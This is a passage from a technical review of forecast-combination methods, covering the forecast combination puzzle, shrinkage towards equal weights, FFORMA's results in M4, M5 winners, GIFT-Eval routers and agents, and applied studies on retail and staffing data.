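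Boosting increasingly fits noise in later rounds, whereas extra trees in a random forest only make the average steadier. FFORMA's loss makes this worse by moving weight to the model that appears best. With the noise levels above, in a leaf of six series, two equally good models differ by more than 0.1 about one time in five. In a large leaf, a gap of that size gives one model practically all the weight after 94 rounds. XGBoost's protection against small leaves slows the shift but does not stop it.

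Tuning can overfit too. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) reports an experiment on 1,000 samples of 64 points from an artificial classification problem. For each sample, a classifier's settings were adjusted step by step to lower its cross-validation error. On average, that error kept falling, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose slowly, because further steps fitted accidents of the sample. Cawley and Talbot conclude that a score used for tuning needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be unbiased. Leave-one-out cross-validation, for example, is almost unbiased but can still be overfitted.

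FFORMA's search scored each trial on about 20,000 series, so its scores were much less noisy than scores from tiny samples. But anyone who reuses a test set to choose settings still tends to overestimate how well the chosen settings perform. If a forecaster tries 100 equally good settings whose scores have independent noise, the best will look about 2.5 standard errors better than it is, on average. Ingel and colleagues found that other settings would have lowered their method's OWA from 0.903 to 0.848, but they could find those settings only by using the published outcomes.

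### Candidates that have seen the answers

The retailer in the last section had to retrain its neural network for each forecast origin, because a network looks more accurate than it is on outcomes it trained on. Adding rows to the meta-learner's training data doesn't help, since every row has the same bias.

Because M4 contains near-copies, a cut-off within each series does not always keep later outcomes out of the training data. A network trained on the first T days of every daily series has not trained on series A after day T. But if the same stretch appears in the first T days of series B, the network has trained on those outcomes anyway. A retailer who knows the dates and removes duplicates can avoid this, but M4's contestants could not because the organisers had removed the dates.

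### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Even with clean data, learned weights often lose to a simple average. This is known as the forecast combination puzzle, a term that *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package* (Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer, 2018) traces to Stock and Watson in 2004. The puzzle can be explained exactly for squared errors.

Take two unbiased forecasts with errors e₁ and e₂, and give the first a weight of w. The combined error is

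we₁ + (1 − w)e₂ = e₂ + w(e₁ − e₂)

Its mean square is a quadratic function of w, and the coefficient of w² is D, the variance of e₁ − e₂. A quadratic rises from its minimum by that coefficient times the squared distance, so

MSE(w) = MSE(w\*) + D(w − w\*)²

where w\* is the best weight:

w\* = (variance of e₂ − covariance) ÷ D

If the error variances are 1 and 1.2 and the covariance is 0.9, then D = 1 + 1.2 − 1.8 = 0.4 and w\* = 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75.

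| Weight on the first forecast | MSE | Excess over the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (second forecast alone) | 1.200 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 1.000 | 0.025 |
| 0.75 (best weight) | 0.975 | 0 |
| 1 (first forecast alone) | 1.000 | 0.025 |

Equal weights are far from the best weight, w\*, but they raise the expected squared error by only 0.025, or about 2.6%. A learned weight varies with the data used to learn it. If that data is independent of the new forecast errors, the learned weight raises the expected squared error by D times its own mean squared error as an estimate of w\*. It therefore beats equal weights on average only if its root-mean-square error is below 0.25.

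Selection does even worse here. A selector that always picked the better forecast would only tie with the simple average, and each wrong choice would add 0.2 to its error. With two forecasts, picking one can beat averaging them only if the best weight is above 0.75 or below 0.25.

When the weight is estimated by least squares from T past errors, its variance is roughly 0.975 ÷ (0.4T), so its root-mean-square error falls below 0.25 once T exceeds 39. The number of past errors needed grows quickly with more candidates. According to Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, estimating the weights of m forecasts causes a relative loss in accuracy of (m − 1) ÷ T, even under the conditions most favourable to least squares. With nine models, a gain of 2.6% would offset this loss only after 312 past errors, or 26 years of monthly data.

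Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this estimation error. They recommend that anyone who does estimate weights ignore the covariances and weight each forecast in proportion to the inverse of its mean squared error. In the example, this gives the first forecast a weight of 0.545, which is much easier to estimate than the optimal weight and lowers the excess from 0.025 to 0.017, about a third of the possible gain. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, adds that competing forecasts often have similar error variances, in which case the small bias from equal weights adds less error than estimating the weights would.

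Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues derive the same extra term in *The forecast combination puzzle*, the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. They also show that a weight estimated from the same data as the forecasts can make the combination biased even when neither forecast is. In their simulation, two forecasters each predict the next value of a series from one past value, and the weight is estimated from 30 observations. When the best weight is near one half, the estimated optimal weight gives an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights, which matches the formula's 1 ÷ T. When the best weight is far from one half, the estimated weight does up to about 15% better than equal weights. Weights that ignore the covariance achieve nearly all of that 15% gain, and usually lose well under 1% when the best weight is near one half.

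Weiss and colleagues warn that regression weights vary widely when forecasts are highly correlated. The formula shows that this does limited damage at first, because when two forecasts are nearly identical, D is small, which makes the weight hard to estimate but also means that errors in it add little to the combined forecast's error. An extreme weight becomes dangerous if the forecasts drift apart after the forecaster has fixed it.

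The possible gains depend on the pool. Elliott and Liao studied professional forecasts of US economic growth. Among 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted at least 40 of the same quarters, the simple average beat estimated optimal weights on new data about half the time. The forecasters had similar error variances and strongly correlated errors, which leaves little to gain. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network that learned to combine exponential smoothing with ARIMA beat the equal-weight average of the two in about 49–59% of cases, depending on the dataset. The gains can be larger when the pool has a very bad member. On M4's daily data, a learner gained a great deal by identifying the seasonal naive method as poor, which doesn't require a precise weight.

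### What learning across series changes

A meta-learner estimates weights from many series, which reduces the variance but adds a bias, because similar series don't all have the same best weight. Suppose 100 yearly series share the same features, and their best weights average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each series has six past errors and a D of 0.4. Because r is 0.05, the 100 series provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

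| Source of the weight | Variance | Mean squared bias | Excess MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 0.103 | 0.041 |
| Six errors of the series itself | 0.406 | 0 | 0.163 |
| All 100 similar series | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.026 |

Learning weights from the series itself gives four times the loss of equal weights. Learning from the group is better than either, although every series gets a weight that is slightly wrong for it. Another 9,900 series of the same kind would lower the variance only from 0.024 to 0.020, because they share the same shocks. Most of the remaining loss is the bias of 0.040. Better features could reduce it by splitting the series into more homogeneous groups, but smaller groups have higher variance. Tree depth and minimum leaf size control this trade-off.

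The table assumes that the group's average weight stays the same over time. If the 100 series come from a single unusual period, the learned weight can be far off for all of them, and pooling won't correct it.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Several origins.** Averaging each model's errors over four independent origins halves the noise, so the bias of the apparent winner in the first example falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Averaging also reduces the effect of shared shocks. The support for this remedy is mainly arithmetic of this kind. FFORMA and FFORMPP each used one origin per series, so their M4 results don't show how much additional origins would have helped.

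In Cawley and Talbot's experiment, stopping the tuning after 30 to 40 steps would have given the lowest average test error. The best number of steps depends on the data, so a forecaster has to choose it using rows kept out of both training and the final test. Stopping early also keeps FFORMA's weights closer to equal.

**Shrinking towards equal weights.** A forecaster can replace the learned weight ŵ by

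λ × ½ + (1 − λ) × ŵ

If ŵ is unbiased with variance v, and the best weight is a distance b from one half, the excess is lowest at λ = v ÷ (v + b²). In the two-forecast example, b is 0.25. A learned weight with a root-mean-square error of 0.25 has the same excess as equal weights, 0.025, and averaging the two reduces it to 0.0125. If the learned weight's error is 0.5, using it alone gives an excess of 0.1, while λ = 0.8 reduces the excess to 0.02. In practice b is unknown, so λ must also be estimated, but choosing a single λ for all series on held-out series adds little noise.

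*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) describes a related approach by Diebold and Shin, who add a penalty that pulls the weights towards the simple average instead of towards zero. They also developed versions that drop some forecasts and shrink the remaining weights towards equality. The choice of shrinkage method seems to matter less than shrinking at all. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) estimates the weights on one period and tunes the amount of shrinkage on a later one. At longer horizons, no shrinkage method clearly beat the others, even on the tuning period.

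By Elliott and Liao's formula, cutting a pool from nine models to four reduces the error added by estimating weights from 8 ÷ T to 3 ÷ T. They also propose searching for the subset of forecasts whose simple average had the lowest past error. Their simulations use eight forecasts of equal accuracy and 100 past errors. In one case, two forecasts have independent errors and the other six are near-copies of one another, so the best combination averages only the first two. In the other case, the correlations are random. The numbers are mean squared errors on new data.

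| Method | Six near-copies | Random correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible weights | 1.500 | 1.385 |
| Estimated optimal weights | 1.614 | 1.490 |
| Equal weights | 1.735 | 1.407 |
| Estimated weights shrunk towards equal | 1.702 | 1.406 |
| Inverse-error weights | 1.735 | 1.408 |
| Average of the best subset | 1.530 | 1.448 |

Removing near-copies improves accuracy a lot, and a forecaster can often spot them by comparing the forecasts, without estimating anything. When the correlations are random, searching for a subset does worse than keeping all eight forecasts, because the search can also pick a subset that did well by chance. The shrinkage rule stays close to equal weights in both cases, which is safe when the correlations are random but loses much of the gain available when there are near-copies. Inverse-error weights cannot help in either case, because all eight forecasts are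 equally accurate.

A small example of the same effect comes from M4, where Ingel and colleagues took the median forecast of five models, two of them ARIMA. Dropping either ARIMA model would have lowered the OWA on daily data from 0.995 to about 0.98, but they learned this only from the test outcomes.

**Falling back to an average.** When the leading candidates are close, the apparent winner probably won by luck, and the average is rarely much worse than the true best. TimeRouter's fallback, for example, helped on long horizons. If the pool may contain a bad member, a trimmed mean is safer than a simple average. It typically drops the highest and lowest 10% of the forecasts, according to Weiss and colleagues. With nine models, that is less than one forecast from each end, so a forecaster would have to trim more or use the median.

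**Margins against favoured candidates.** Suppose a network has a MASE of 0.85 on series it trained on but would have 1.0 on new data, and the best other model scores 0.95. Under the 12% margin in TW3Cast, the network would have to score below 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.836, so it is excluded. The same margin would exclude a candidate that had not trained on those series and really was 10% better, so it should apply only to candidates with a known advantage. The forecaster can measure that advantage by comparing the network's lead on windows it trained on with its lead on windows after its training data end. TW3Cast combined the margin with extra training and averaging, so its results don't test the margin directly.

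## Results in competitions and public benchmarks

In competitions, contestants submit their forecasts before the organisers release the outcomes, so they cannot tune a meta-learner on those outcomes. In public benchmarks the outcomes are already available, and a forecaster who tunes on them can nearly always find a setting that appears to perform well. However, benchmarks stay open for years, so they cover much newer models.

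### The M4 rules and the benchmark

M4 ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018 and offered €27,000 in prizes, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. The organisers drew the 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000. Contestants had to forecast every series, could add 95% prediction intervals, and were ranked on their point forecasts by OWA. The organisers released the actual values on 4 July, after the competition had closed, so nobody could tune an entry on them.

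The benchmark was the simple average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. The first forecasts a flat line, the second extends the recent trend, and the third also extends the trend but adds less growth at each step. Suppose a series stands at 100 and has been growing by 4 a step, and the third method keeps 80% of the growth from one step to the next. The forecasts for three steps ahead are then 100, 112 and 107.8, which average 106.6. The benchmark therefore projects a little over half of the recent growth. This is cautious, and it is hard to improve on across many economic series.

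*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reports that more than 50 teams sent valid entries and only 17 beat the benchmark average. Of those 17, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical methods. All six pure machine-learning entries lost to the benchmark, and only one of them beat Naive2.

Twelve of the 17 most accurate M4 entries were combinations, but how strongly this supports combining depends on how many of the other entries were combinations too. Pawlikowski and Chorowska (2018), in *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models*, note that combining was very popular in M4. If most teams combined, most of the good entries would be combinations even if combining gave no advantage. The benchmark that averaged three simple methods is better evidence, because it beat about two thirds of the entries.

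### The three leading entries

| Place | Entry | OWA | What it learned from many series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network | 0.821 | The forecasts themselves |
| 2 | FFORMA | 0.838 | Weights for nine models, from features |
| 3 | Weighted ensemble of statistical models | 0.841 | Which models to put in the pool for each type of series |

The scores are from Ankile and Krange. The winner, Slawek Smyl's entry, removes each series' level and seasonal pattern by exponential smoothing and passes the rest to a neural network trained on many series. It is not a meta-learner in the sense of choosing or weighting finished forecasts. According to Smyl (2020), one of the main reasons for its success is that the smoothing parameters and the network's weights were optimised together, so that the smoothing served the final forecast. Makridakis and colleagues report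 that its sMAPE was close to 10% better than the benchmark's.

FFORMA finished 2% behind the winner of the M4 competition. In 2021 the *International Journal of Forecasting* printed a two-page erratum to *FFORMA*. The same issue carried errata of the same length to other papers, which suggests that the correction was not specific to FFORMA's results. The erratum does not affect FFORMA's score of 0.838, which the competition calculated from the forecasts the team submitted in 2018.

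FFORMA's gains depended heavily on the frequency of the series. Compared with the best single candidate in the FFORMS pool, picked with hindsight, its MASE was 26% lower on hourly series, 15% lower on weekly series and about 4% lower on monthly and quarterly series. It was no better on yearly series and 3% worse on daily series. The 773 hourly and weekly series, where FFORMA gained most, make up less than 1% of the collection.

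### How the third-placed ensemble set its weights

Pawlikowski and Chorowska set the weights in five steps, without training a model to map features to them. Their entry therefore shows how well a forecaster can do without such a model.

1. They sorted the series into 13 classes. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series went into separate classes according to a test for trend and, except for yearly data, a test for seasonality. Weekly, daily and hourly series each formed one class.
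2. They chose a pool for each class. Starting with all the models, they tried dropping each in turn, worst first, and put it back if the combination's error on held-out data rose.
3. For each series, they forecast one step ahead from several recent origins: three for yearly data, eight for quarterly and ten for monthly.
4. They averaged each model's sMAPE over those origins and turned the result S into a weight, usually 1 ÷ S².
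5. They scaled the weights to add up to one and averaged the forecasts.

If three models have a recent sMAPE (S) of 2%, 3% and 4%, their weights are 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. Hourly series instead used 1 ÷ S, which spreads the weight more evenly, and weekly series used exp(1 ÷ S), which concentrates it far more. With S as a fraction, as in Pawlikowski and Chorowska's worked example, the weekly formula gives a model with an error of 5% 28 times the weight of one with 6%, so on weekly data the third-placed ensemble was close to selecting a single model.

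Pawlikowski and Chorowska weighted the models by their one-step errors, even for forecasts 18 months ahead. When they instead scored the models on a single longer window, the forecasts were much less accurate, probably because reducing noise by averaging over several origins helps more than matching the forecast horizon.

They found no pool of models for daily series that clearly beat repeating the last value. They used that naive forecast alone when its sMAPE on the held-out data was below 5%, as it was for about 90% of daily series. Finally, for 33% of daily series and 40% of hourly ones, they replaced the combined forecast with one taken from a nearly identical series, much as Ingel and colleagues did.

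FFORMA, in second place, beat the third-placed ensemble by 0.003 in OWA, or 0.4%. This gap may understate the contribution of FFORMA's 42 features, because part of the ensemble's score comes from the near-copies, which have nothing to do with weighting. Ingel and colleagues cut their daily OWA by 9% with near-copies. Daily series account for about 9% of FFORMA's total MASE, because their MASE is more than twice the average, so a cut of that size would lower the overall MASE by about 0.8%. It would lower the OWA by about half as much, since daily percentage errors are small. Without near-copies, the ensemble might have trailed FFORMA by 0.006 or 0.007.

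On this rough estimate, a learned mapping from 42 features beat hand-picked pools and backtest weights by less than 1%. The two entries also had different candidate models, so this small gain may not all come from the features. FFORMA beat equal weights by about 18% in MASE in the comparison by Kang and colleagues, but most of that advantage disappears against a pruned pool weighted by recent errors. But FFORMA needed no manual tuning of the pool, whereas Pawlikowski and Chorowska set their parameters by hand, one at a time, and call the choice of models the hardest part of the work.

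They also found that a model's own accuracy is a poor guide to whether it belongs in the pool. Neither averaging all the models nor averaging only the top few was ever best. Adding the naive forecast often helped, even though it was often the worst model on its own. A meta-learner trained on FFORMA's loss, which rewards only individual accuracy, cannot learn when a weak model would improve the combination.

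### Later work on the M4 data

Since July 2018, anyone has been able to score a new method on M4 as often as they like. Researchers may try several designs and publish only the best, so a small improvement on M4 is now weaker evidence than it would have been in the competition.

Ankile and Krange designed DONUT, short for "do not utilize human beliefs", to replace the human choices of features and of a narrow pool of models. A recurrent network learned to compress and rebuild each series, and the compressed version supplied extra features. DONUT's OWA of 0.830 is worse than the 0.821 that Smyl reached without seeing the outcomes. Ankile and Krange also report two different values for DONUT's MASE, 1.636 in the text and 1.544 in a table. Only 1.544 is consistent with DONUT's OWA being lower than FFORMA's, since FFORMA's MASE was about 1.55.

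Van Zyl (2023), in *Late Meta-learning Fusion Using Representation Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, gave several meta-learners the same five candidates: ARIMA, Theta, damped-trend smoothing, the M4 benchmark and Smyl's winning entry. FFORMA-N replaces the boosted trees with a small neural network trained on which model was best. DeFORMA keeps FFORMA's loss but learns its features directly from the series, using a network design first developed for images. N-BEATS is a neural forecaster that uses none of the five candidates, and van Zyl copied its scores from earlier papers. The last column weights each frequency by its number of series.

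| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.804 | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.860 | 0.985 | 0.847 | 0.853 |
| Smyl's entry alone | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.864 | 1.046 | 0.440 | 0.833 |
| FFORMS | 0.752 | 0.830 | 0.817 | 0.740 | 0.981 | 0.423 | 0.810 |
| FFORMA-N | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.813 | 0.718 | 0.979 | 0.428 | 0.806 |
| N-BEATS | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.703 | 0.974 | 0.464 | 0.805 |
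| FFORMA | 0.732 | 0.816 | 0.800 | 0.725 | 0.983 | 0.415 | 0.794 |
| DeFORMA | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.802 | 0.700 | 0.972 | 0.423 | 0.792 |

The FFORMA row is a new run with a stronger pool of models, so it is not comparable with the competition score of 0.838. The official OWA also averages errors over all series before dividing by the benchmark's average errors, which is why Smyl's entry has 0.833 here and 0.821 in the ranking.

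All four meta-learners beat both equal weights and the strongest single candidate. They share a pool of candidates, so the table compares selection and weighting more cleanly than the competition does. FFORMA's error is 2% lower than that of FFORMS, which uses the same features to pick one model. FFORMS and FFORMA-N learn only which model won on each series, and they do about equally well although FFORMS uses trees and FFORMA-N uses a neural network. FFORMA learns from the sizes of the errors and does better than both, as the argument against training on the winner alone would predict.

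However, van Zyl's design gave the meta-learners an advantage that no contestant had. The candidate forecasts are those that teams submitted to M4, which cover only the competition period, so the meta-learners must have trained on the outcomes of nine tenths of the series and then forecast the remaining tenth over the same period. They could learn which models happened to do well in that period. Equal weights and Smyl's entry did not use this information, so some of the 7% gap between equal weights and FFORMA probably comes from the shared period. Near-copies of daily series in different folds would add to the gap.

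Learned features made almost no difference. DeFORMA beats FFORMA on four of the six frequencies, but by only 0.002 overall. On median OWA, which a few very hard series cannot distort, DeFORMA is ahead on three frequencies, tied on one and behind on two. Van Zyl finds it surprising that DeFORMA does best on weekly and daily data, because a network that learns its own features usually needs a lot of data and M4 has only 359 weekly series.

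On the hardest M4 series, the ten best entries mostly made nearly the same errors, because the series changed their pattern after the forecast origin. No choice of weights for combining models can reduce these errors much.

### M5: averages of similar models

According to van Zyl, the top entries in M5, a competition to forecast Walmart's sales, averaged models trained in parallel and relied on gradient-boosted trees, often with neural networks.

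According to the organisers' paper on M5, the winner trained boosted trees on sales pooled by store, by store and product category, and by store and department. The winner trained two versions of each model, one of which used its own forecasts as inputs for later days, and took an equal-weight average of the six forecasts for each product. The second-placed entry also averaged boosted trees equally, then adjusted the results to agree better with a neural network's forecasts of the totals. The third was an equal-weight average of 43 neural networks.

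None of the top five entries set weights from features of the series. One reason may be that their forecasting models already adapted to these features. A boosted-tree model trained on thousands of products can split on the department, the price or the share of days without sales, and so use different rules for milk and model aeroplanes. FFORMA also splits on features, but it can only weight forecasts from models that were each fitted to one series. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models*, attribute part of the success of the top methods in both M4 and M5 to training across many series.

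The combination puzzle suggests another reason. Six versions of the same kind of model, trained on overlapping data, make similar errors. The variance of the difference between their forecasts, D in the earlier formula, is then small, so even the best weights would gain little over equal ones. M5 included no controlled test of a feature-based meta-learner, so it doesn't show that one would have failed with a more varied pool.

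### GIFT-Eval: routers and agents at the top

Meta-learning has returned to the top of the rankings with pretrained forecasters. Anyone can submit results to GIFT-Eval at any time, and its public leaderboard ranks every entry on each of the 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. Thierry and Rochet computed the standings by mean MASE rank on 14 September 2026, adding their own TW3Cast to the 129 public entries.

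| Position | Entry | Mean rank | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | STRIDE with Synapse | 14.9 | Weights several pretrained forecasters |
| 2 | EXAONE-Forecast-Agent | 19.2 | No public description |
| 3 | TW3Cast | 19.4 | Fixed table chosen by backtest |
| 4 | LS-MoE | 19.7 | Declared as agentic |
| 5 | LS-Agent | 21.7 | Declared as agentic |
| 6 | Falcon-Agent | 22.5 | Declared as agentic |
| 7 | CastStar | 22.6 | Learned gate over pretrained forecasters |
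| 8 | limix_moe | 22.7 | Declared as agentic |
| 23 | Toto 2.0, fine-tuned | 33.8 | Single model |
| 36 | TiRex-2 | 44.2 | Single model |
| 44 | Chronos-2 | 47.2 | Single model |
| 57 | TimesFM 2.5 | 53.5 | Single model |

The leaderboard's "agentic" label covers multi-step systems of very different designs that use agents or language models to reason about forecasts, generate them or select among them. In the leading entry, STRIDE trains a small language model on written reasoning about time series and feeds its internal states into a pretrained forecaster. Synapse then weights several pretrained forecasters and adjusts the weights at forecasting time.

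CastStar is the most similar to FFORMA among the eight. Its gate selects or weights pretrained models using simple features of the series and facts about the dataset, such as the frequency. According to Xie and colleagues, a router's weights can also come from validation data, the models' past performance, similarity to earlier cases, or fixed rules about domain and horizon. TW3Cast uses past performance, and the earlier TimeRouter learns from both features and recent errors.

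Language models can also choose among forecasting models. Salesforce, the software company whose researchers maintain GIFT-Eval, built MoiraiAgent because no pretrained model is best on all kinds of data. Chronos-2, for example, is strong on energy and cloud-computing data but weaker elsewhere. MoiraiAgent reads the series and any text about its context, decides whether to cut off old history, and calls forecasting tools. The part available for download from Salesforce's *MoiraiAgent* page picks the best forecast from a set of candidates. Neither MoiraiAgent nor TSOrchestra, which also uses a language model to pick among pretrained forecasters, was in the top eight in September.

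The leader's mean rank of 14.9 means that, on average, about 14 other entries beat it on each combination. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026) introduces a language model trained on time series, which ranked third when its developers added it to the 133 complete submissions of 23 September. Adding it raised the mean rank of STRIDE with Synapse from 15.124 to 15.412. A new entry moves an existing one down a place only on combinations where the new one ranks higher, so the rise of 0.288 over 97 combinations means that TeeMoE beat STRIDE with Synapse on 28 of them. By the same calculation, it beat the second-placed EXAONE-Forecast-Agent on 42.

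By November the ten entries at the top were all agentic, according to *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026).

### Routers against single models and simple averages

A method can rank far ahead of others on the leaderboard while being only slightly more accurate. TimeRouter's relative error was about 3% lower than that of Chronos-2, its best candidate model, and TW3Cast's specialists and averages improved on its backtest winners by a median of 2%. The leaderboard includes few simple averages to compare these methods with.

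*Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026) compares a forecasting agent called FASE with five pretrained models and their equal-weight average. The comparison uses mean MASE, relative to the seasonal naive method, over 11 combinations from five datasets on cloud computing, business software, car parts and electricity.

| Forecaster | Relative MASE |
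|---|---|
| FASE | 0.767 |
| Best of the five models for each combination, in hindsight | 0.772 |
| Toto 2.0 (smaller version) | 0.783 |
| Equal weights | 0.785 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.789 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.802 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.805 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.823 |

The agent beats equal weights by 2.3% and Toto by 2.0%. Equal weights come within 0.4% of the best single model and don't require knowing which model that is. The agent and equal weights are nearly tied on the three electricity combinations, and equal weights are slightly ahead on car parts. The agent gains most on one of the cloud-computing datasets, where Toto is much better than the other four models and equal weighting dilutes its forecasts. Similarly, in van Zyl's comparison, learned weights gained most over equal weights on hourly series, where Smyl's entry was far better than the average of all five candidates.

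How much a router can gain also depends on the pool of models, and it can gain less when the best single model is stronger. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares six pretrained models on GIFT-Eval by eight structural properties of the series. At short horizons, TimesFM 3.0 has the lowest error on six of the eight, and its average relative error is 0.626, against 0.636 for Toto 2.0 and 0.644 for Chronos-2. Switching to the best model for each property would lower the average only to 0.624, so a router that used only these properties could gain about 0.2%. The possible gain is larger at medium horizons, where Chronos-2 has 14% lower error than TimesFM 3.0 on one property. A router can also use differences between individual datasets that don't show up in these averages.

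### What the leaderboard cannot show

The order of entries on the leaderboard depends on the scoring rule. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* tests which entries are statistically distinguishable from the leader. By mean MASE rank, STRIDE with Synapse, EXAONE-Forecast-Agent and LS-MoE are statistically tied for the lead. By the geometric mean of relative errors, EXAONE-Forecast-Agent leads, but 17 entries are statistically tied, including TimesFM 3, a single pretrained model. Under the second rule, the leaderboard provides no clear evidence that agents and routers are better than the best single model.

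One entry is 43rd by mean rank and 7th by geometric mean error. It is probably TurkForecast, a fine-tuned Chronos-2 that Thierry and Rochet placed 45th in September and that is seventh in the list of the 17. Such a gap could arise if, for example, an entry were 1% worse than 40 close rivals on 90 combinations but had half their error on the other seven. It would rank 41st on the 90 and first on the seven, so its mean rank would be 38, but its geometric mean error would be 4% lower than theirs. A retailer whose data resemble the seven would want this model, but most others would not.

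The outcomes are public, so entrants can score their own forecasts before submitting, and the leaderboard cannot show how many versions they tried. Thierry and Rochet state that they tuned nothing on the official results but concede that this protection is only procedural. Entrants declared that the models in seventeen entries had access to test data, and none of those entries is in the November top ten. But the makers of a router may not know everything its pretrained models were trained on. The outcomes of the M4 series in GIFT-Eval, for example, have been public since 2018.

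For a retailer, the leaderboard's most important omission may be what makes an entry accurate. STRIDE with Synapse changes how a forecaster is trained and how several forecasters are weighted, and its position reflects both changes. EXAONE-Forecast-Agent has no published design. Measuring what the weighting adds would require running the same pretrained models with equal weights on all 97 combinations and submitting the result as a separate entry.

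## Applied studies and tests on unseen series

Some applied studies average the forecasts of one pool of candidate models with equal weights, with weights from past errors, and with weights from a meta-learner, a comparison the leaderboards lack. In the two studies of business data that do this, the meta-learner's weights beat weights from past errors by about 1%. Fewer studies test a meta-learner on series, collections or candidate models it has not trained on, and their gains are harder to interpret.

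### Daily, hourly and 15-minute series

In *Forecast combination in high frequency data*, van der Slot (2021) tested whether FFORMA also works at higher frequencies than those of most M4 series. The test used 2,504 series from customers of Quinyx, which makes staff-planning software. The series record quantities such as visitor numbers and burgers sold, and all end before the Covid-19 pandemic.

The forecasts reach four weeks ahead for daily data and two weeks for the rest. The pool has nine models, including ARIMA, two kinds of exponential smoothing, linear regression, a random forest and boosted trees. The meta-learner trained on an earlier window of every series and forecast a later one, so the test includes no unseen series.

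The simple average uses the five models that did best on earlier data. Inverse-error weighting uses the best eight and weights each in proportion to 1 ÷ MASE on the window just before the test.

| Series | Best single model on earlier data | Simple average | Inverse-error weights | FFORMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,244 daily | 0.851 | 0.744 | 0.683 | **0.658** |
| 1,110 hourly | 0.928 | 0.878 | **0.859** | 0.864 |
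| 150 at 15 minutes | 1.550 | 1.418 | **1.378** | 1.401 |
| All, as reported | 0.902 | 0.830 | 0.799 | **0.795** |

Overall, FFORMA's MASE is 4% lower than that of the simple average and 0.5% lower than that of inverse-error weights, though the results by frequency imply that the second gap is nearer 1%. The difference between FFORMA and inverse-error weights is not significant in van der Slot's rank test. All of FFORMA's gain over inverse-error weights comes from daily data, where it is 3.7% better. Inverse-error weights are better by 0.6% on hourly data and 1.7% on 15-minute data.

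One possible reason is that two weeks of hourly data contain up to 336 observations, while four weeks of daily data contain 28. A model's recent error is therefore a more reliable guide to its accuracy on the hourly data, and features add less. The inverse-error weights could probably be improved further, because van der Slot used a single window to save computing time, while Pawlikowski and Chorowska averaged over several.

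The trees split most often on the month of the forecast, which van der Slot had added to the 42 features and which is unavailable for M4's undated series. Adding each candidate's rank on the validation window improved the fit to the training data but raised the MASE from 0.795 to 0.798, which suggests overfitting. Recent errors had helped in the experiment by Kück, Crone and Freitag on NN3.

Van der Slot also compared training on one sector's series with training on series from all three sectors (education, finance and hospitality). Adding the other sectors helped in four of the eight comparisons and hurt in four, and never changed the MASE by more than 1.5%. The largest gain, 1.4%, was for the smallest group, 63 education series at 15-minute intervals. A company with several hundred series of its own therefore seems to gain little from adding series from another industry.

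Inverse-error weights suit hourly data and FFORMA suits daily data, so a meta-learner could choose between combination methods. Gastinger, Nicolas and colleagues (2021) propose this in *A study on Ensemble Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, after testing combination methods on about 16,000 datasets from M3, M4, M5 and a database of economic statistics. Combining helped, but no combination method was clearly best. In van der Slot's data, a random forest that picked one method for each series had a MASE of 0.797, no better than using FFORMA throughout. Applying FFORMA a second time, to the forecasts of four combination methods, lowered the MASE to 0.789.

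### Weekly grocery sales

*Retail sales forecasting with meta-learning* (Ma and Fildes, 2020) studied weekly sales of six product categories, including milk, beer and coffee, in 100 stores over 153 weeks. The data were divided into 15 overlapping windows of 55 weeks, each starting seven weeks after the one before. In each window, the candidate models trained on the first 48 weeks and forecast the last seven. The first ten windows gave 83,944 training rows for the meta-learner and the last five gave 36,194 test rows, so all the test outcomes came after the training outcomes.

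Five of the nine candidate forecasting models fit each series separately, including exponential smoothing and a regression on past sales, prices and promotions. The other four, which include a random forest and boosted trees, each train on all the series together.

The meta-learner is a convolutional neural network, which learns small filters that slide along a series and respond to patterns in it. One half of the network takes in past sales, and the other takes in prices, displays, advertising and calendar events, including those already planned for the forecast weeks. A softmax then produces nine weights. Unlike FFORMA's loss, the loss is the squared error of the combined forecast. Ma and Fildes divide it by the candidates' average squared error so that big sellers don't dominate.

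The table shows each method's mean absolute error relative to that of the best single model, boosted trees, as a geometric mean over series.

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Network with sales and promotions as inputs | **0.968** |
| Network with sales only | 0.970 |
| Network with hand-picked features | 0.970 |
| FFORMA with features of sales and promotions | 0.974 |
| FFORMA with features of sales only | 0.977 |
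| Weights from past accuracy | 0.978 |
| Equal weights, all nine models | 0.986 |
| Equal weights, best four models in training | 0.996 |
| Boosted trees alone | 1.000 |
| Network that picks one model | 1.050 |

The best network has an error 1.8% lower than equal weights, 1.0% lower than weights based on past accuracy, and 0.6% lower than FFORMA. Ma and Fildes call the gains over the more sophisticated ensembles modest. The comparison with FFORMA slightly favours the network, because FFORMA used the settings that Montero-Manso had tuned for M4, while the network's settings came from the grocery data.

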